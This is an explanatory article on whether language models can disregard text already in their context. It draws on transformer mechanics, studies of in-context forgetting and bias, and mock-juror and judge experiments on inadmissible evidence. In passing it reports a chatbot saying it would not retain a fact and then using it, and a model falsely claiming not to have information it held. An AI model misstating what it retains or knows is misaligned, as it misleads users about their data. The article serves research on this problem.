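# Can language models disregard information already in their context?

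## What it means for a model to disregard text

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes a reply one small piece at a time and computes each piece from all the text that precedes it. That text is the model's context, which includes the user's question, the operator's standing instructions, and any attached documents, earlier turns of the conversation and results from tools such as web search. People often want a model to disregard part of its context, and they usually ask it to do so in the prompt.

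Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and one application mentions that the applicant's parents are wealthy. The bank's rules don't count family money unless the family signs as guarantor, so the prompt ends by telling the model to ignore any information about family wealth and to answer yes or no. An order to ignore information like this is a disregard instruction. The model answers yes. That answer alone doesn't show whether the parents' wealth influenced the model, and neither would the model's claim to have ignored it.

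### How text enters the computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe component by component. The model starts by cutting the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turning each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, which passes up through a stack of layers. Researchers call it the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel: each part of the network reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. For any one position, a layer does this:

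state after the layer = state before + output of attention + output of the feed-forward block

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Attention is what carries information from one position to another.

At each position, an attention head (each layer has several) computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The head multiplies the value vector from each of those positions by its weight and adds the sum to the running state. At the end of the prompt, the network converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In the loan case, the two tokens that matter are "yes" and "no".

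In this procedure, "wealthy" has a key and a value like any other token, and later positions give it some weight without any prior decision to use the sentence about the parents. The weight may be tiny, but in the standard design it is never exactly zero, because softmax does not output zeros.

The system also keeps keys and values in a store called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Once a pair is in the cache, it can contribute to attention at every later step, as *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) notes while working out which pairs a system can safely drop.

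Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the disregard instruction comes at the end of the prompt, the model has already processed the sentence about the parents, and the text after it, without the instruction. If the instruction comes first, the model can take it into account while processing the sentence. In both cases, the instruction adds its own keys and values but doesn't delete those of the sentence.

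In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the text between an unwanted passage and a later instruction contaminated. The network computed that text's stored states with the passage in context, so they carry some of its influence. A late instruction can compete with the stored material but doesn't change it. Li and colleagues also hid two random numbers under the same label in long filler text and tried to erase the earlier one. They report that deleting only that number's keys and values can fail completely. The exact method is to recompute every token after the deleted passage.

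Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, tested whether private text can influence a reader that has no direct access to it. The model had two roles, a proposer that reasons privately before making a public statement and a verifier that can read the statement but not the reasoning. Lorup replaced the private reasoning with a block of the same length from another sample, kept the public words fixed, and checked whether the verifier's own text became less likely. Across three versions of the model, its likelihood fell by more than a set threshold in 23.6 to 39.3% of cases. The public words were identical, but the model's internal states for those words still carried some information about the reasoning behind them. When Lorup blocked those states from drawing on the private text, the effect was exactly zero in all 13,734 control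 runs.

An instruction to disregard text may still work. Later positions process the instruction along with the file, and it can change where they attend and what they add to the running state. Networks can also undo their earlier computation. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found heads in a small four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. So a model could process the details about the parents and still give exactly the answer it would have given without them. The architecture allows this but doesn't guarantee it, so whether it happens is a question for experiments.

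### Four things "disregard" can mean

The weakest requirement the bank could set is that the written assessment not mention the parents. This is easy to check but establishes very little, because a model can use a passage without mentioning it. Lorup also tried the usual test for leaks, which plants random strings or absurd claims in the private reasoning and checks whether the other role repeats them. The other role repeated them 0% of the time, whether or not it could see the private text. The swap test, run on the same two arrangements, found influence in 54.4% of cases with the private text visible and 13.6% with it hidden. A model can also mention a fact that did not affect its answer, for example by writing that it has set the parents' wealth aside.

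The bank might instead want the model to leave the parents' wealth out of its stated reasons. But those reasons can differ from what caused the model's answer. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for words whose removal changes what a model writes, although the model predicts that removing them would change nothing. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate a user with a given appetite for risk and no colour preference. The models correctly reported that the user had no colour preference, but incidental colour labels on two investment funds still shifted the estimated effect of the risk setting by 25.5 percentage points.

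The bank's rule requires the answer that the same model would have given to a file without that sentence. This standard applies only to the answer, so the fact can stay in the context and the model can even discuss it. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* tests a closely related ability called "in-context forgetting", which means dropping interfering information while keeping what is useful, with no change to the model's weights. Across about 2,000 multi-turn dialogues, models did well when there was nothing to forget but struggled when there was. The word "forgetting" is slightly misleading, since the text stays in the context.

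Somebody who asks a chatbot to forget a home address probably wants the system to stop storing it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows Microsoft's Copilot stating that it will not retain a fact and then referring to it later, because the fact was still in the chat history. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* When users replaced an old fact with a new one, every system running on the two stronger models gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value was still there, and no system withheld it in more than 30.5% of cases under indirect questions, role-play and similar pressure.

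Deletion is also difficult because the model's later replies can reveal what was deleted. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user says that they live in Paris and then asks about other things. After the two messages that mention Paris are removed, anyone can still work out the city from the later replies. Ohrimenko's rule is therefore to delete every message that the model wrote with the unwanted one in its context, then every message it wrote with any of those in its context, and so on. In the loan file, the equivalent of those later replies would be a summary that the model drafted an hour earlier, calling the applicant "financially well supported".

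### Four kinds of text

Some kinds of information are also harder to disregard than others. The loan file might contain irrelevant text, such as the branch's opening hours in an email footer. It might contain something false or withdrawn, such as a missed payment that a credit agency reported by mistake and has since retracted. It might contain a superseded value, such as a salary of $48,000 on page two that is updated to $55,000 on page nine. It might also contain true information that must not be used, such as the parents' wealth, even though it helps predict whether the bank will be repaid.

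For the opening hours, the retracted payment and the old salary, ignoring the text makes the assessment better, so a model that aims only for accuracy has reason to ignore it even without the instruction. Doing so is still not trivial. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting "Computers are useful" before a question about Germany's capital lowers the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1.

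Suppose a bank's rule tells a model to disregard the wealth of a loan applicant's parents. Leaving it out makes the assessment worse at predicting repayment, so the instruction has to work against whatever in the model makes it good at using evidence. The bank's rule is also the only reason to disregard the sentence about the parents, since the text contains no retraction or later date to show that it is wrong or outdated. And there is no fact to check the result against, because the right assessment is the one the model would have reached without that sentence in its context.

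Ren and colleagues add a mechanical reason. In their experiments, the description of a user's appetite for risk should affect choices about risk but not choices about colour. When they blocked the attention from the question to that description, the unwanted effect on colour fell by 72.1 to 87.8%, but the wanted effect on risk also weakened, because both depend on that attention. The bank would have this problem whenever a fact is forbidden for one purpose and needed for another. For example, the parents' wealth should not affect the approval, but it should affect the decision whether to send the family a guarantor form.

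Role-play is a clean example of text that is true but that the model must not use. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested open-weight models on short scenes in which a flag marked an event as hidden from the model's character, and compared them with scenes that differed only in the flag. The flag stayed in the context throughout. The paper's measure of net use was 74.7 percentage points for speech the character could not hear, 72.0 for private messages the character could not read, and 35.6 for speech in a language the character did not know.

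### Measuring what remains

To find out what a model would have decided without reading a particular sentence in a loan file, researchers can remove the sentence and run the model again. They can't do this with a loan officer who has already read the file. The model's answer on the edited file is called the blinded baseline. Christian and Mazor (2026) use such baselines to study lending, hiring and similar decisions in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They point out that a blinded baseline lets researchers measure bias in a single decision, which isn't possible with people. They record the model's answer as its logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no". This difference equals the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes" when those are the only two options. A value of zero means that "yes" and "no"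 are equally likely.

Two subtractions then define the quantities of interest:

influence = exposed answer − blinded baseline

residual influence = instructed answer − blinded baseline

The exposed answer is the one the model gives when the text is present with no instruction about it. The instructed answer is the one it gives when the text is present with an instruction to disregard it.

In an invented example, the log odds of approval are 1.0 (a probability of 73%) when the file omits the sentence, 2.2 (90%) when it includes the sentence, and 0.4 (60%) when it includes both the sentence and the instruction to disregard it. The influence is 2.2 − 1.0 = +1.2, and the residual influence is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, which is half as large and opposite in sign. The model has overcorrected, so the applicant is less likely to be approved than if the file had never mentioned the parents.

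Someone who compared only the exposed and instructed answers would see a drop of 1.8 and might well call the instruction a success. The final word alone might show no change, because the probability of "yes" is above 50% in every case. The scale also matters. In percentage points, the influence is about 17 and the residual influence about −13, so the residual is more than three quarters the size of the original influence instead of half.

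The blinded baseline has its own limits. The answer a model gives without the information may still be wrong or unfair. Other details, such as an expensive address, may let the model guess the redacted information. Cutting a sentence also moves every later token to a new position, which Lorup found can change a model's scores by itself. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one of equal length keeps the positions the same but adds irrelevant text, which also has effects.

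A more serious gap is that many studies lack an instruction-only control, in which the model gets the same disregard instruction with a file that contains nothing to ignore. This control matters because an instruction to ignore family wealth may make a model more cautious about lending to anyone. In the invented example, suppose that adding the instruction to the file without the sentence lowers the log odds to 0.3.

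| Invented log odds of approval | No instruction | Disregard instruction |
|---|---|---|
| File without the sentence | 1.0 (73%) | 0.3 (57%) |
| File with the sentence | 2.2 (90%) | 0.4 (60%) |

Under the instruction, the sentence makes a difference of only 0.1. The model is ignoring the sentence about the parents rather well, and nearly all of the apparent overcorrection comes from the wording of the instruction. If the instruction-only answer had been 1.0, the same residual influence of −0.6 would have meant that the model was marking the applicant down for having wealthy parents. The bank would want to know which problem it has, because rewording the instruction might fix the first but would not obviously fix the second.

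*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) gives good reason to expect wording effects of this size. It gave models logically related versions of an instruction that required an exact count, and compliance was 20.5 percentage points lower for one version built on "avoid" than for the plain positive version. An instruction can also have unintended effects on behaviour. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models had a tool whose description used the language of strain, and an added instruction told them to treat that language as cosmetic. The description's effect on Gemini was numerically larger with the instruction than without it. Claude Opus 4.5 did not use the tool in any of 10 runs with the instruction, compared with 32 uses without it.

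Christian and Mazor's design has 65 blinded prompts, one per scenario, but no second set that adds the disregard instructions to them. They can therefore measure how far an instructed answer is from the baseline, but not how much of that distance is due to the instruction's wording. The missing runs would be easy to add, at least for a general instruction such as "Please IGNORE all gender and race information", which can be added to a redacted file unchanged. An instruction to ignore the fact that this applicant's parents are wealthy would not work, because it would reveal the fact that had been redacted.

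Xie and colleagues use a control to check that the system took in the fact before being asked to forget it. They keep the fact in the conversation and replace the request to forget it with small talk of similar length. If the system still cannot produce the fact, it never took it in, so failing to produce it after a request to forget does not count as forgetting.

Averages can hide most of this. Suppose the disregard instruction raises the log odds by 2.0 for every applicant, whether or not their parents are rich. The gap between the two groups can then be zero even though every answer is 2.0 away from its baseline. Or suppose the instruction raises the log odds by 2.0 for half of the applicants with rich parents and lowers them by the same amount for the other half. The average residual influence is again zero, but none of those applicants got the answer that a blinded model would have given.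 Christian and Mazor observed a milder version of this pattern, in which instructions shrank most group differences but moved individual answers further from the baseline. They argue that a bias in one person's favour does not help someone harmed by a different bias.

Averaging the absolute value of each gap prevents opposite shifts from cancelling. Ren and colleagues do this even for different orderings of the same two options. It also helps to check that the answers still respond to the text the model is allowed to use, since a model that rejects every applicant shows no group bias. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose context contained whole conversations and requests to forget particular facts. In 66 of the 81 cases where it failed to preserve a fact that nobody had asked it to forget, it gave a blanket reply that it did not have the information.

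## Three positions on whether an instruction to ignore is enough

Researchers disagree about how much an instruction like the bank's can achieve. Some think the only reliable way to stop a fact from influencing a decision is to leave it out of the context. Others think a clear instruction works well enough for most purposes. A third group thinks disregarding text is a skill that models lack mainly because nobody has trained them in it. Few researchers hold any of these views without qualification, and most report findings that support one of the other views.

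### Only removal works

Christian and Mazor start from what a fair decision-maker has to do. A loan officer who has read about the parents' wealth can't unlearn it, and can only estimate how much it has shifted the decision and correct by the same amount. In the invented example, the model would have to work out that the sentence adds 1.2 to its log odds and then subtract 1.2. People are bad at such estimates. In studies of hindsight bias, people who know an outcome misjudge what they would have thought beforehand, even when researchers tell them to guard against this.

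Christian and Mazor doubt that more capable models would estimate better, because a larger model that simulates itself also has a larger model to simulate. But a model can instead send a redacted question to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer.

This argument assumes that a model is first influenced by the fact and then corrects for it. A model might instead give the fact almost no weight while computing the answer, in which case it wouldn't need to estimate its own bias. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, give a reason to doubt that models can do this on request. They argue that people discard the old value of something when a new one arrives, and can also discard it when told to. A transformer has only its attention weights, which filter well enough when little in the context competes with the right answer, but on their account an instruction can't improve that filtering.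 Models in their tests could correctly identify the end of the list as the location of the value they needed, but this did not make them better at retrieving it.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) hypothesize that an instruction to avoid a word can itself cause the word to influence the text, because the model has to attend to the word to avoid it. Writing a story takes many small choices about setting, character and imagery, and the word can affect any of them. If a model is about equally inclined to write about an office and an orchestra, the forbidden word "violin" can lead it to choose the orchestra, while a stricter order to stay away from violins can lead it to choose the office, so the word affects the story in both cases. Their evidence for this mechanism comes from the models' writing, not from inside the network.

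Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), two researchers at Meta, made an earlier case for removal in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*. They blame the way transformers attend to text, and partly the training behind it. A model learns to predict the next word, and a name that has appeared once in a passage is likely to appear again. When they put two sentences about the Californian city of Saratoga before a question about where the mayor of San Jose was born, three models answered Saratoga. They propose having the model rewrite the prompt without the irrelevant parts and then answer from the rewritten version alone. They warn that the original prompt may still affect the answer if it stays in the context.

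All of these researchers qualify their positions. Christian and Mazor found that instructions reduced some differences between groups, and they accept that knowing a fact sometimes makes a decision fairer. Their models also left gendered pronouns in some of the questions they were supposed to redact. Holtzman and West report that secrecy instructions remove much of the signal for most models, that short jokes reveal nothing, and that single secret words are a limited test. Weston and Sukhbaatar note that a rewrite can lose something important. Their method also depends on a model following an instruction about what to leave out, which is close to the ability in dispute.

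Wang and Sun concede two results that are the hardest to reconcile with the view that only removal works. Larger models resisted old values better, and one prompt helped substantially. That prompt was a made-up exchange in which the user asks for the current values, the assistant answers, and the user then announces a new task. Since the prompt deleted nothing, text can evidently lose much of its influence while it is still in the context, at least when something marks it as part of a finished task.

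### A good instruction is usually enough

The case for instructions is largely practical. Somebody has to find a passage before they can remove it, and the bank may need the same passage for the guarantor form. An instruction takes only one sentence. Developers also put a lot of work into making models follow instructions, so later models may be able to disregard on request what current ones can't. The bank mostly needs decisions it can defend, and it may not care whether they match a blinded baseline, which can itself be wrong.

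In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) judge instructions by a standard of this kind. They gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 yes-or-no decisions about people in 70 scenarios and varied each person's age, race and gender. Their discrimination score is zero when a group does as well on average as the comparison group, regardless of what a blinded model would have decided. Changes to the prompt, such as adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences. Tamkin and colleagues still do not endorse using models to automate the high-risk decisions they studied.

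The early experiment behind this position comes from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). Shi, Chen and colleagues took 100 school arithmetic problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each, in many variations. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence, that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, doesn't change the answer, which is 24. In some versions, Shi and colleagues also began the prompt with "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."

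The experiments used four kinds of prompt with OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Three included one solved example, written out as steps, as a series of smaller problems, or as a short program. The fourth had no example and contained only the instruction to think step by step.

| Prompting method | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence added | Sentence and instruction added | Share of the loss recovered |
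|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in steps | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 24% |
| Smaller problems | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 19% |
| Short program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 8% |
| No example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Compared with accuracy on the original problems, which had no irrelevant sentence, the instruction recovered at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy. A stricter count, which includes only problems the model solved whichever irrelevant sentence it got, gives a similar result. With the stepwise example, the model solved 6 of the 100 problems by this count, and the instruction raised this to 15.

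Part of the loss may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one method had solved, so almost any change of wording could have reduced the number of correct answers. Their instruction also didn't tell the model which sentence was irrelevant. The bank's instruction names the fact to ignore, which makes the task easier in that respect.

The study also tested the line "Solve grade school math problems" without the sentence about ignoring. This did not help significantly, so the gain came from the instruction to ignore. That instruction made little difference on ordinary problems, where accuracy went from 60.3% to 58.8% on one set and from 77.6% to 78.7% on another.

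Shi and colleagues therefore support this position only in part. They conclude that models can follow such an instruction "to some extent" but that the fundamental problem remains. However, when they sampled 20 solutions per problem, two of the prompting methods produced at least one correct solution 99.7% of the time. The models could therefore almost always still reach the right answer, although the irrelevant sentence had made it less likely.

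The models in that experiment date from 2022 and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. Irrelevant text still distracted some later models, though. Later in 2023, Weston and Sukhbaatar tested Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat on the same kind of problem, with irrelevant sentences on the same topic. It solved 51.7%, and 61.3% when it first rewrote the problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built artificial problems in which they could control the distraction precisely. Irrelevant text still led models to choose wrong lines of reasoning and make arithmetic errors. Training on strongly distracting examples helped, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

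However, irrelevant text isn't always harmful. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), when Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, its top guesses included "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, its guesses moved to "Spanish". Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in every model tested except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had extra training to follow instructions. Defenders of instructions would predict that exception, but it is a single small model.

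### Disregarding is a skill that models can learn

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, think a model should rank its sources. Relevant context comes first, then the model's parametric knowledge, then irrelevant context, which should have no influence at all. For the irrelevant case, they train the model towards this target:

trained model's answer to (context + question) = original model's answer to the question alone

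The right-hand side is the original model's blinded baseline, so the training aims directly at zero residual influence. The target stays the same even when the original model's answer was wrong. This avoids a problem with ordinary training data, which often pair a question with a passage that doesn't contain the answer and still require the correct answer. Li, Rawat and colleagues found that such data teach models to ignore passages in general, including the ones they should use.

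That finding is also their best argument against a built-in limit. If the training data determine how much a model uses its context, better data should make it better at using context only when appropriate. They also mention a technique from image generation that could let users adjust the influence of the context after training. Such methods change decoding, the step in which the system picks each next word from the model's scores, without changing the weights.

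In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether a rule in the context has authority over the question at hand, which they call jurisdiction. In one of their prompts, a user presents a home-made law of mechanics, in which force is mass times final velocity divided by time, along with three worked examples. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The home-made law gives 24 newtons and real physics gives 8, so a model that answers 24 has learned the rule but applied it where it has no authority.

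Models don't seem to learn this just by being larger or more capable. Among answers that matched one of the two rules, those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched the real one 55.08% of the time, and five other leading models ranged from 13.56% to 44.78%. Standard training in learning from examples often made smaller models worse. *When Context Misleads* instead trains models on pairs of prompts that contain the same question, but the rule applies in only one of them.

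These results are weaker evidence against relying on instructions than they seem, because none of the prompts include an instruction to ignore the home-made law. In the mechanics example, the user even says that the law applies to real objects. A low score shows that models don't disregard such a rule unprompted, but they might do so when asked.

Both groups concede that the skill is incomplete. Li, Rawat and colleagues trained only for question answering, had to build a new dataset for each model, and expect some failures to remain. Their method also selects what to ignore by relevance, which would not help the bank, since the parents' wealth is relevant but forbidden. In *When Context Misleads*, the best trained model still chose the real answer only 43.33% of the time. Deleting the worked examples from the prompt helped far more than training on this benchmark, raising that rate by an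 average of 29.83 points in untrained models, compared with an average of about 10 points from training across four models.

### The questions in dispute

1. Is human failure a guide to what models will do? Christian and Mazor say that models share a human weakness, while Wang and Sun say that models fail where people succeed. Both could be right, because estimating a decision one would have made is a different task from dropping an outdated value. But then "people can't do it either" is not a general argument for removal.

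2. Do instructed answers match the answers of a model that never saw the text? If they usually do, the theoretical case for removal loses most of its force. If they don't, its opponents can still reply that the instructed answers are acceptable, and they would need to say by what standard.

3. Does the kind of text matter? In Shi and colleagues' experiment, code-davinci-002 with the stepwise example solved 80.7% of problems when the added sentence was off the topic and 63.1% when it was on it. Both kinds were useless for the answer. Success with useless text would not show that a model can set aside something true and informative.

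4. Does influence count if the output never quotes or mentions the text? Someone who only wants a password kept out of a reply may not mind a change in the imagery of a story. The bank would mind, because its rule is about the decision.

5. Is the limit built into the transformer? Wang and Sun and Weston and Sukhbaatar think it largely is, and Li, Rawat and colleagues trace much of the problem to training data. A transformer that reliably matched its blinded baseline after training would settle this against a built-in limit. One training method that falls short settles very little.

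6. What repairs the problem, and at what cost? Removal requires someone to find every trace of the text. Training requires access to the model and may not carry over to new tasks. Instructions are available to anyone, so even a partial effect is useful if the user can tell how partial it is.

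## Jurors and judges told to ignore inadmissible evidence

Judges have long told jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence, and psychologists have tested such instructions on mock jurors since the 1950s. Christian and Mazor treat people's record of following them as a warning about language models. The strength of that warning depends on what people fail at and why, and the record is more mixed than the popular view that nobody can disregard evidence they have heard.

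### What courts ask of jurors

Some rules of evidence keep out information that would make verdicts less accurate. An old conviction, for instance, may turn jurors against a witness even if it is weak evidence that he is lying. Other rules exclude information that would improve accuracy, because using it would do harm outside the trial. For example, clients speak frankly to their lawyers only if a court can't use the conversation against them later. The parents' wealth in the loan file is similar, because it would improve the prediction but the bank forbids using it.

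Courts try to decide whether evidence is admissible before jurors hear it. If a witness mentions inadmissible evidence anyway, the judge tells the jury to disregard it. A judge can also give a limiting instruction, which permits one use of the evidence and forbids another. For example, jurors might be told that they may use a defendant's criminal record to decide whether to believe his testimony, but not to decide whether he committed the crime. The bank gives a limiting instruction when it forbids using the parents' wealth to decide on the approval but allows using it for the guarantor form.

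American appeal courts presume that jurors follow instructions to ignore evidence. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, writes that judges are careful to call this a presumption because few of them believe it. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson of the Supreme Court called it "unmitigated fiction". The Supreme Court has made exceptions where the presumption became too hard to maintain. It does not trust jurors to ignore a confession that turns out to be inadmissible, or to use a defendant's confession against him but not against a co-defendant in the same trial.

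Courts presume the same of judges, who see a great deal of inadmissible evidence because they are the ones who rule on it.

### Why the reason for excluding evidence matters

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) is the largest summary of the jury experiments, pooling 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. Jurors sometimes complied better when the judge gave a reason.

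A 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers shows how much the reason for excluding evidence can matter. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes it in detail. College students read a summary of the murder trial of a man accused of killing his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The evidence was weak, apart from a wiretapped phone call in which he incriminated himself to a friend. One group never learned of the recording. The judge admitted it for another group and excluded it for the remaining two, giving each a different reason.

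| What the mock jurors read | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No recording | 24% |
| Recording, admitted as evidence | 79% |
| Recording, excluded because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| Recording, excluded because the words were inaudible | 24% |

The first row is the human equivalent of a blinded baseline. The recording's influence was 55 percentage points. The instruction about the warrant removed a little under half of that effect, leaving a residual influence of 31 points. The instruction about the sound quality removed all of it.

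The last row doesn't prove that people can disregard evidence when they want to, because a judge who says that nobody can make out the words is also telling jurors that the recording is worthless. A juror who cared only about the truth would ignore it without being ordered to. The missing warrant doesn't make the recording less informative, so only the jurors told about the warrant had to set aside something they had reason to believe.

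Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt found a similar split outside the courtroom in a 1994 experiment that Wistrich and colleagues also describe. Students rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale from one to ten. Those who had heard nothing bad about her gave her 9.33 on average, and those who had heard negative gossip gave her 6.58. In a third group, the person who passed on the gossip then asked the students to disregard it, saying she probably shouldn't have told them. This group's average was 6.71, so the request had almost no effect. In a fourth group, the gossiper said she had been thinking of somebody else. The average there was 8.09, still well below 9.33 even though the students had been told the gossip wasn't about this teaching assistant.

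The third group is the relevant one for the bank, because the bank is in effect saying that the file shouldn't have mentioned the parents. If an instruction works on a retracted missed payment, that would not be good evidence that the same wording works on the parents' wealth.

Giving jurors a reason doesn't always help, though. In a 1995 study by Kerri Pickel, mock jurors complied better when the judge gave no explanation than when the judge explained the law. Wistrich and colleagues list experiments in which instructions had no effect, a partial effect or a complete one, and some in which jurors overcorrected and favoured the side that had asked for the instruction. They conclude that people do better when the information is unemotional, when they have little else to keep track of, when they don't need it to reach a sound decision, and above all when something has damaged its credibility.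 Any remaining influence does its harm in close cases. In one early study, an inadmissible tape swayed mock jurors when the other evidence was weak but made no difference when it was strong.

Instructions can also backfire. In a study from the 1950s, thirty mock juries listened to a recorded trial about a car accident. Juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when they learned he was insured. When the judge told juries to disregard the insurance, the average was $46,000. This result is famous, but it comes from only about ten juries in each group. Every jury also heard something about insurance, so the study has no true blinded baseline.

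### Seven experiments on judges

Judges might be expected to do better than jurors because they have legal training, know why the rules exist, and regularly practise disregarding inadmissible evidence. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at five judicial conferences. Each judge read and decided several short cases. For each case, some judges got a version without the inadmissible information. Others got a version that included it, and were usually asked to rule on whether it was admissible before deciding the case.

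The table's right-hand column covers only judges who excluded the information themselves or whose materials left it inadmissible. For the search, it covers judges who knew what the police had found and had to decide whether the search was justified before it took place.

| Information the judges should not have used | Judges without it | Judges who had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | $1,396,000 average award | $612,000 |
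| Settlement demand of $10 million | $808,000 average award | $2,210,000 |
| Privileged conversation with a lawyer | 55.6% ruled for the plaintiff | 29.2% |
| Accuser's sexual history | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | $778,000 average award | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | 78 months in prison | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | 23.9% found the search justified | 27.7% |
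| Confession after police refused a lawyer | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% |

The settlement case concerned a schoolteacher who lost his right arm when a delivery truck hit him. The judges had to set his damages, and the materials reminded them that settlement talks were inadmissible. A few large awards inflate the averages, but the medians changed too. The median fell from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one.

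In the privilege case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. On a tape of a conversation with his lawyer, he admitted that he had been too nervous to ask for one. Twenty-four judges excluded the tape as privileged, but only 29.2% of them found for him. Another twelve admitted the tape, and 25% of them found for him. The comparison is rough with so few judges, but it gives no sign that excluding the tape made much difference to the outcome.

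In the sexual assault case, the issue was consent. The defence offered witnesses to the accuser's past, which Arizona law forbids as evidence. Judges who excluded this evidence convicted less than half as often as judges who had never heard it. In another case, an injured mechanic had old convictions for swindling retirees out of their savings. These had a weaker effect: judges who excluded them awarded him 12% less on average than judges who had never heard of them, a difference just short of statistical significance.

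In the sentencing case, a drug offender had cooperated with prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them. He revealed that he had helped a cousin make methamphetamine and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend tested it. Of the thirteen judges who didn't learn this, twelve gave the minimum of 78 months and one went below it. Of the thirteen who learned it and refused to count it, only six gave the minimum. The increase averaged about eight months. Sentencing guidelines left little room for a large increase because they confined these judges to a range of 78 to 97 months.

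Because of that limit, Wistrich and colleagues recommend schedules for vague categories such as pain and suffering, so that a judge who has been influenced has less room to act on that influence. A bank could similarly have its model fill in a fixed scoring sheet. The sentence about the parents' wealth could still affect an individual score, but the sheet would cap how far it could move the decision.

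The judges did ignore some very damaging facts. In the search case, a police officer thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine near a parked BMW. Some judges decided whether to grant a warrant, while others ruled on the search afterwards, knowing that it had turned up ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon. The two groups' decisions were nearly the same. In the confession case, a robbery suspect asked twice for a lawyer before he confessed. His confession correctly described where the robber had dropped his mask and gun, which the police hadn't told him. The judges who excluded the confession convicted him about as rarely as those who had never read it.

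These two results rule out large effects but not small ones. The researchers calculated that the search experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points.

Wistrich and colleagues aren't sure why judges succeeded here. They doubt that judges simply care more about constitutional rights, since the attorney-client privilege is also an important rule. Appeal courts are more likely to review these decisions, which may make judges more careful. Judges may also have a rule of thumb for cases where officers say they smelled drugs. A judge who applies such a rule doesn't consider the outcome of the search, and so doesn't have to correct for its influence.

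They also suggest, less reassuringly, that judges who knew about the confession may have become more convinced of the suspect's guilt but also demanded stronger proof before convicting. The two shifts would then have cancelled out on average, but not necessarily for any particular judge.

Judges chose whether to exclude the evidence, and those who found it most persuasive may have been the ones who let it in. The comparisons leave those judges out, so they probably overstate how well judges in general disregard evidence. Experiments on models can avoid this problem.

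### Trying to write a better instruction

If plain instructions work poorly, fuller ones might work better. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) tested four additions in a case about a fatal shooting in a bar. The defendant claimed self-defence, and the inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. The additions were a defence lawyer questioning why the prosecution had raised the evidence, the judge explaining why it was a poor guide to guilt, jurors promising at the start to disregard anything inadmissible, and jurors giving advice on how future jurors could do so.

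In their first study, Sandberg and colleagues tested all sixteen combinations of the four additions on 322 people. Only the interaction of all four was statistically significant. Not-guilty votes rose from 48% with none of the additions to 60% with all four. But Sandberg and colleagues did not correct for testing fifteen separate effects. With fifteen independent tests, the chance that at least one reaches significance by luck is a little over half.

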